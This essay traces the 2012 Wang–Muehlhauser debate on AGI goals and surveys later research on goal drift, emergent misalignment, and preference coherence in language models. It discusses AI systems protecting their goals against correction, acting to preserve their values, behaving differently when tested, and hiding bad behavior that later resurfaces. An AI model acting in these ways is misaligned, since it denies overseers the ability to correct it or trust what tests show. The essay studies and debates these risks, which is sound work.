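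Neither man considered what happens if both are right. A system has the same reason to protect an alienated goal as an original one. If charging has become the robot's dominant goal by the time it can protect its goals, it will protect charging. Its designers, having lost control of the goal early on, would then be unable to correct it.

Alienation also does not remove the other convergent goals, since electricity and spare parts are useful to a robot whether it cares about parcels or charging. But Bostrom notes that an agent that has no easy way to gather resources, or that has rivals as powerful as itself, may find that gathering more is not worthwhile. So whether a machine seeks more resources depends more on its power than on whether it reasons ideally.

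### Predicting success and predicting harm

Muehlhauser agreed with Wang that fixed final goals would not make an AGI's exact behavior predictable, because behavior also depends on knowledge and resources. But he thought that the more knowledge and resources a system has, the more confident people can be that it will achieve its final goals. He wrote that if a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through the video game Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, one could be pretty confident that it would. He thought the problem was that nobody knows how to tell such a machine to do what people want.

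Wang worried instead that an AI could cause damage out of ignorance in a new situation, even if people agreed on the right goals and found a way to enforce them. Similarly, a well-meaning cook can serve peanuts to a guest whose allergy nobody mentioned.

These claims are compatible. Muehlhauser feared a machine that achieves a badly chosen goal, and Wang pointed out that a machine can also fail to achieve a good one. More knowledge makes the cook's mistake less likely, though under AIKR new situations keep arising. But more knowledge does not make a badly chosen goal safer, and a machine that is better at achieving it can do more damage.

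The two positions conflict over whether anyone would know the system's goal. The Mario example stipulates a single final goal, whereas NARS acts on the combined force of many goals, whose strengths change with experience. Someone could know its design and every original goal and still not know which goal will dominate a year later. Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that an AGI's behavior will be predictable in principle, because its builders will understand the general mechanism. But they also say that knowing the design of NARS is not enough to predict accurately how it will process a task. An accurate prediction would require knowledge of everything the system had experienced, which nobody is likely to have for a system at work in the world.

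### Education or design

If experience shapes goals, the obvious way to influence a machine's goals is to control its experience, especially early on. This is what Wang meant by education. He thought intelligence itself was morally neutral. He did not claim education would guarantee safety, since nobody can fully control what a system experiences.

Muehlhauser was not sure he disagreed. The most promising approach to Friendly AI that he knew of also involved learning. The machine would learn human values and then work out what people would value if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. But this still seems to require a lasting goal of finding out those values and acting on them, and Wang did not believe any goal was safe from change. Wang also asked where the specifications would come from, since people agree on almost nothing. Muehlhauser saw this as a problem to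 work on.

Muehlhauser admitted that Friendly AI might be incoherent and that it "looks impossible right now". He wrote that problems often look impossible until somebody has a few key insights, and that solving this one might be the only way to secure a good future. Wang thought AIKR ruled out any guarantee of safety, however much research people did. He is right if a guarantee means certainty about what will happen in the world, but Muehlhauser's case for advance research only requires that it improve the odds. Engineers calculate a bridge's loads before they build it, even though they can't be certain it will never fall.

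Later in 2012 Wang developed his position in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*. He criticized Yudkowsky for assuming that an AI's goals could be known to remain stable after it had modified itself many times. He thought no system with limited resources could ensure this. He also answered the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose earlier work on "basic drives" Bostrom had built on. Wang agreed that AGI systems were very likely to derive goals such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, but argued that a system with many goals need not pursue any of these at all costs. People also have goals that would be dangerous if nothing else mattered to them. For both people and machines, Wang proposed keeping such goals from becoming dominant rather than keeping them from forming.

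Wang accepted much of the convergence argument. His comparison with people is less reassuring, because other people of roughly equal power also help to restrain each person. One LessWrong reader of the dialogue asked how dangerous an average person would be with significantly superhuman power. An agent can have several competing goals without any of them protecting other people.

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) made the case for education at greater length in *Safe Baby AGI*. They argued that hand-coding all the knowledge of an adult, or even a child, is close to impossible, so a practical AGI will have to start in a relatively harmless, baby-like state and learn. They also argued that any safety proposal made before there are running AGI systems to study rests on weak conjecture, and that education is the best hope. But their expectation of a harmless start is also a conjecture about systems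 that did not yet exist. That expectation also applies mainly to the first system of its kind, since developers could copy a trained system and start the copy as an adult.

Readers of the dialogue argued about the comparison with children. One pointed out that no upbringing makes a human as self-sacrificing as a worker ant, so education works only within limits set by inborn nature. A machine's designer would therefore still have to solve part of the problem. Another thought that developers would have advantages over parents, because they could monitor an AGI's thoughts, raise it in a controlled virtual world and copy the designs that turned out well. A third worried that a machine thinking 10,000 times faster than people would act before anyone could teach it anything. Someone replied that its developers could slow it down.

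A discussion of testing raised the more serious difficulty that an intelligent machine, unlike an airliner, might behave differently when it is being tested than when it is in use. Good behavior early on would then be weak evidence of what the machine will do once it has more power.

### Which research should come first

Wang thought that people who do not know how to build an AGI have no chance of knowing how to make one safe, and that they would learn most of what they needed by working with baby AGIs. Muehlhauser answered with a list of open problems and said that most of them do not require knowing how to build an AGI. His example was finding out what humans want, which philosophers and AI researchers could already study.

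Supporters of advance work later cited precedents. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* mentions covert channels, which leak information through parts of a computer system not meant for communication. Researchers studied them successfully decades before anyone saw them in use, but they had real computers to study. Research on encryption that would withstand quantum computers is a closer parallel, because it began in anticipation of machines that did not exist. However, those researchers had a precise mathematical description of what a quantum computer could do, and nobody had one for AGI that both Wang and Muehlhauser would have accepted.

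Muehlhauser gave another reason for starting early in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Engineers who write autopilot software need certain guarantees about its behavior, so they use a very different architecture than they would if they only wanted to solve the problem with little design effort. He called the analogy imperfect, but if it holds, people who first build an AGI by the easiest route and then study its safety may have to start again.

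Wang and Muehlhauser also disagreed about slowing down other research. Wang had written that higher safety can come only from more research on all related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether that was true of every subject, and whether humanity should vigorously pursue research on making the virologist Ron Fouchier's altered H5N1 bird flu virus even deadlier. He said he was not broadly comparing AGI to a supervirus and only wanted to understand Wang's reasons. Wang replied that nobody currently had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down, though people were free to promote their own line of research.

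A reader defended Wang by pointing out that scientists know enough about flu to tell which experiments are dangerous. The reader argued that AGI research was nowhere near that stage, and that asking researchers to stop was like telling the virology pioneer Dmitri Ivanovsky in 1892 not to study viruses until he knew it was safe. The flu example still shows that "more research on all related topics" is too sweeping as a general rule. Whether AGI is an exception depends on how much evidence of danger people should require before they slow down, and Wang and Muehlhauser never agreed on that.

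The first commenter on the dialogue used Wang's pessimism to argue against him. If nobody can design a safe AGI, and making one is like raising a child but with a far less certain outcome, there may be reason to spend less on safety design, but not to keep funding capabilities. Wang's view instead makes building an AGI sound irresponsible. Other readers doubted that anyone could cut funding widely enough to stop progress worldwide. Their objection is that a slowdown isn't feasible, which doesn't show that it would be undesirable.

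Wang's best answer is that slowing capabilities research would also delay the baby AGIs from which he expected people to learn about safety. This gives him a reason to build some of them. But if they are meant to teach people how to educate an AGI, it makes sense to keep them weak and study each one before building a stronger one. That approach is much closer to Muehlhauser's recommendation than to leaving the pace of research unchanged.

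## Evidence since 2012 on the points in dispute

In 2012 Wang and Muehlhauser argued mostly from theory, because no system was general enough to settle much of their disagreement. Researchers can now study large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and can converse, write software and use tools. Researchers also have better theories of how an agent with limited computation should reason.

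### Theories that build in the limits

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer begin with a complaint much like Wang's. Suppose an agent can have 60 cents for certain, or a dollar if the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π is 1. Standard Bayesian theory requires the agent to work out the digit, which is almost certainly beyond any computer. If the agent can't predict the digit better than chance, it should take the 60 cents.

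Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard that such an agent can meet. The agent makes an endless series of decisions and estimates its reward each time. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The standard has two parts:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
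- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if its record in those tests gets worse without limit.

The record is the total reward in the tests minus the total that the hypothesis predicted:

$$\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - h_t)$$

Here $M$ is the set of tests, $r_t$ is the reward in test $t$ and $h_t$ is the prediction. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends betting on a remote digit of π and predicts 90 cents. Over ten tests it will earn about $5 instead of the predicted $9, and over a hundred about $50 instead of $90, so the agent can keep rejecting it. If it predicted 49 cents, its record would improve and the agent would have to take it seriously. The agent eventually learns to bet when the certain payment is below 50 cents and to take the payment when it is above.

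This partly answers Wang, since it shows that a limited agent can approach a sensible standard without being a cut-down AIXI. Oesterheld and colleagues agree with Wang that no theory can determine how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem. But their guarantees hold only in the limit and don't cover the first thousand decisions, while a system under AIKR may meet a problem only once. Their agent also considers only the reward from its present decision, so the theory has little bearing on the long-term goals that worried Muehlhauser.

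Another group, which includes Hutter, has changed AIXI itself. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with hypotheses about whole universes that contain it, so it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. This matters when the agent meets a copy of itself and each must choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. If each would gain by betraying, whatever the other did, an agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own will betray it. The new agent expects its copy to choose as it does, and therefore cooperates.

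Meulemans and colleagues think their theory is a useful model of current AI agents, which also predict both percepts and actions. However, their universal agent is still an idealization that considers every computable universe. Unlike AIXI, it is part of its world, but it has the same unlimited computation, which was Wang's main objection.

### What happens as language models grow

Wang denied that a limited system must approach an ideal as its resources grow. One way to test this on language models is to see whether larger ones have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model is inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of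 the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, as an ideal agent would.

The rankings came from one-letter answers about imaginary outcomes, though, and a consistent ranking matters less if a model doesn't act on it. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome they had ranked highest just over 60 percent of the time.

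Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied longer reasoning. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and divided a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 9 half the time and 5 the other half. Its average answer is 7, so the squared bias is 9. The variance is 4. The error is the sum of the two, 13, and the incoherence is the variance's share of the error, 4/13, or about 0.31. A model that always answered 7 would have an incoherence of 0, because it would make the same mistake every time.

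Hägele and colleagues adapted this measure to multiple-choice questions and software repair. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance, even when the comparison was between long and short attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more coherent and sometimes less so.

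Incoherence is only the share of the error that comes from variance, so a rise in it supports Wang less than it seems to. If a larger model reduced the squared bias in the example from 9 to 1 and the variance from 4 to 2, its error would fall from 13 to 3 while its incoherence rose to 0.67. The larger Qwen3 models performed better at every level of difficulty. So on tasks with a known right answer, the larger models came closer to the ideal, although their remaining mistakes on hard questions were often erratic.

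More computation can also reduce the erratic part directly. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. An agent can't average over an action it can take only once, such as sending an email.

Both studies suggest that some limited systems approach some features of an ideal agent. This is compatible with Wang's claim that convergence isn't guaranteed, but it makes it harder to assume that theories of ideal agents are irrelevant to real machines.

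### Wang's three conditions and a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. It easily meets Wang's requirement that a system be finite, because it has a fixed number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

It only partly meets the requirement of working in real time. Many tests let the agent finish its turn before anything else happens, just as AIXI's environment waits for AIXI. An agent in a real office may receive new requests while it is busy, and a late answer may be useless. But the software around the model usually controls when it is interrupted. Unlike NARS, the model does not divide its time among tasks by priority.

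Openness is the easiest of the three to recognize. The agent accepts tasks and facts on any subject if they are in a format it can read, and a new fact may contradict what it learned before.

How an AI agent can use a new fact depends on whether it learns the fact in training or during a task. In training, developers use huge amounts of data to adjust the agent's parameters, and the changes last. During a task, the parameters normally stay fixed, but the agent can use a new fact while it is in the text the agent is processing, and can save notes. If the agent learns from one customer that a shop has moved, it can tell the next customer only if its notes or instructions include the move.

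The agent works under conditions close to those AIKR describes, since it has no perfect procedure for most of what people ask it to do. But it does most of its lasting learning before it starts a task, whereas NARS keeps revising its beliefs as it works, which is a serious difference by Wang's definition of intelligence.

### Wang on language models, and the record of NARS

Wang does not think language models are the kind of AGI he had in mind. He argued in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) that ChatGPT summarizes how people solve problems and does not solve them itself. From "A is B" and "B is C" it follows that A is C, whatever the letters stand for, but ChatGPT reasoned well in many cases and became confused in others. Wang attributed the difference to how much training data it had on each subject. He also thought such systems would probably not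 find solutions beyond what people already knew. That prediction was wrong, because language models have since proved new mathematical theorems.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang (2025) granted that language models can solve many reasoning problems and that new versions usually fix some earlier failures, but he objected to how they do it. Unlike NARS, a language model has to learn its rules of inference from examples, the same way it learns that thunder follows lightning, so Wang considers its reasoning less reliable and harder to justify. He suggested using language models as tools for NARS. Wang may be right about the mechanism, but his objection doesn't establish a limit on what such a model can achieve, which was Muehlhauser's concern.

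NARS has remained a small research project. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) introduced a more readable programming language for it, because the standard notation puts off newcomers. In one example, the system twice observes a sequence of seeing food, grabbing it and having it. The next time it sees food and has the goal of getting some, it grabs. In another example, it must pick up a key and then unlock a door, but Brady warns that longer plans are not guaranteed to work.

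Some basic questions about NARS's goals are also unsettled. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that is meant to avoid being hurt. It believes that pressing a button is followed by no hurt with a frequency of 0.9, but that pressing it while a light is on leads to hurt with a frequency of 0.7. Programmers have often written "avoid hurt" as the goal "not hurt". NARS can then derive pressing the button as a way to achieve "not hurt", although doing nothing would work just as well. It may even press the button when the light is on, because 0.9 outweighs 0.7.

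Xu, of Temple University, proposes a separate category of "anti-goals" for things to avoid, and checked it on four minimal cases. This repair may well work, but Wang's view of safety depends heavily on how a system derives its goals, and the theory's account of this still had an important gap in 2026.

Language models can answer difficult science questions and repair real software, which shows that a system can become broadly capable without Wang's design. It doesn't show that NARS could never do the same, since nobody has given it comparable computing power and data. Nor does it support AIXI as a practical design, because nobody built these models by simplifying AIXI. Wang said in 2012 that only actual research could show which kind of AGI would become real. So far, research has had more success with a kind of system that neither he nor Hutter was building.

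### Whether goals drift or persist

Researchers can also use language models to test whether an agent keeps pursuing a means after it has served its purpose, as in Wang's goal alienation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The lasting goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent first had to pursue profit as a step toward that goal, then notice when the fund had met a set target and switch back.

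The researchers compared the percentage of available money the agent put into low-emission companies with and without the profit phase. If it was 80 percent without the phase and 60 percent with it, the drift score was 0.2. They also measured whether the agent failed to sell the high-emission shares it already owned.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases scored zero for drift in all 240 runs, including some after 64 rounds of profit-seeking, though it sometimes kept a few old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. When it also received messages urging it to seek profit, it usually named the wrong goal when asked about its goal.

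This resembles goal alienation, but the cause seems to be different. NARS loses track of a goal's purpose because it can't keep checking every connection, while these agents still had their original instructions in their context. The agents drifted less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with equally long filler, so the length of the text doesn't explain much of the drift. The researchers suspect that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, but they call part of their evidence only suggestive.

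Newer models keep to their assigned goals better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave agents the goal of profit and sent them messages that favored low emissions. Apart from GPT-4o mini, every model they tested kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds, with only minor fluctuations. But several drifted when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across these experiments.

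In another test, the researchers changed the instructed goal from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models had missed the change or chosen to ignore it. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually did switch, which suggests that the standard version had missed the change.

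Those experiments did not change the models' parameters. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can change a model's behavior much more widely. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025). As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated questions too. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

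*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, which reduced the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method. Wang's argument allows for this kind of partial correction.

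Wang was right that experience can change a system's behavior in ways its designers did not intend. But the same results make education look less reliable as a route to safety. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless examples hid the bad behavior from general tests, but it returned when a question resembled the original training. A teacher who saw only the general tests would have thought the later training had worked.

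The newer models' resistance to pressure fits Muehlhauser's expectation that more capable systems would keep their goals better. Researchers have also found that language models sometimes act to preserve their present values, which Arike and colleagues take as a sign that models may have goals of their own. However, the newer models may resist pressure because they are better at following instructions, rather than because they are protecting a final goal.

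The fine-tuning results fit both men's views, since the models were probably in no position to prevent the change.

### Whether safety work can come before the systems

Wang thought people would learn how to make AGI safe mainly by working with early versions of it. Much of today's safety work does depend on having models to study. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on evidence that nobody could have collected in 2012, including experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an assessment of the current models' behavior.

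METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who wrote the review, call it relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, so even this outside check relied on evidence that Anthropic had gathered from its own models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

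Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting unnoticed. That kind of safety comes from a model's limits rather than its values.

If models are safe partly because they are weak, each improvement weakens the case that they are safe. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Studying a weak system may therefore reveal less about its stronger successor than Wang hoped. This supports Muehlhauser's case for developing methods before anyone needs them, even if that work has to be done on existing models.

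By 2012, Bostrom had described goal preservation and Wang had described goal alienation, years before anyone could look for either in a language model. Researchers learned what to look for from these ideas, but could not have used them to predict that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would return to its original goal after 64 rounds while GPT-4o mini drifted after 16.
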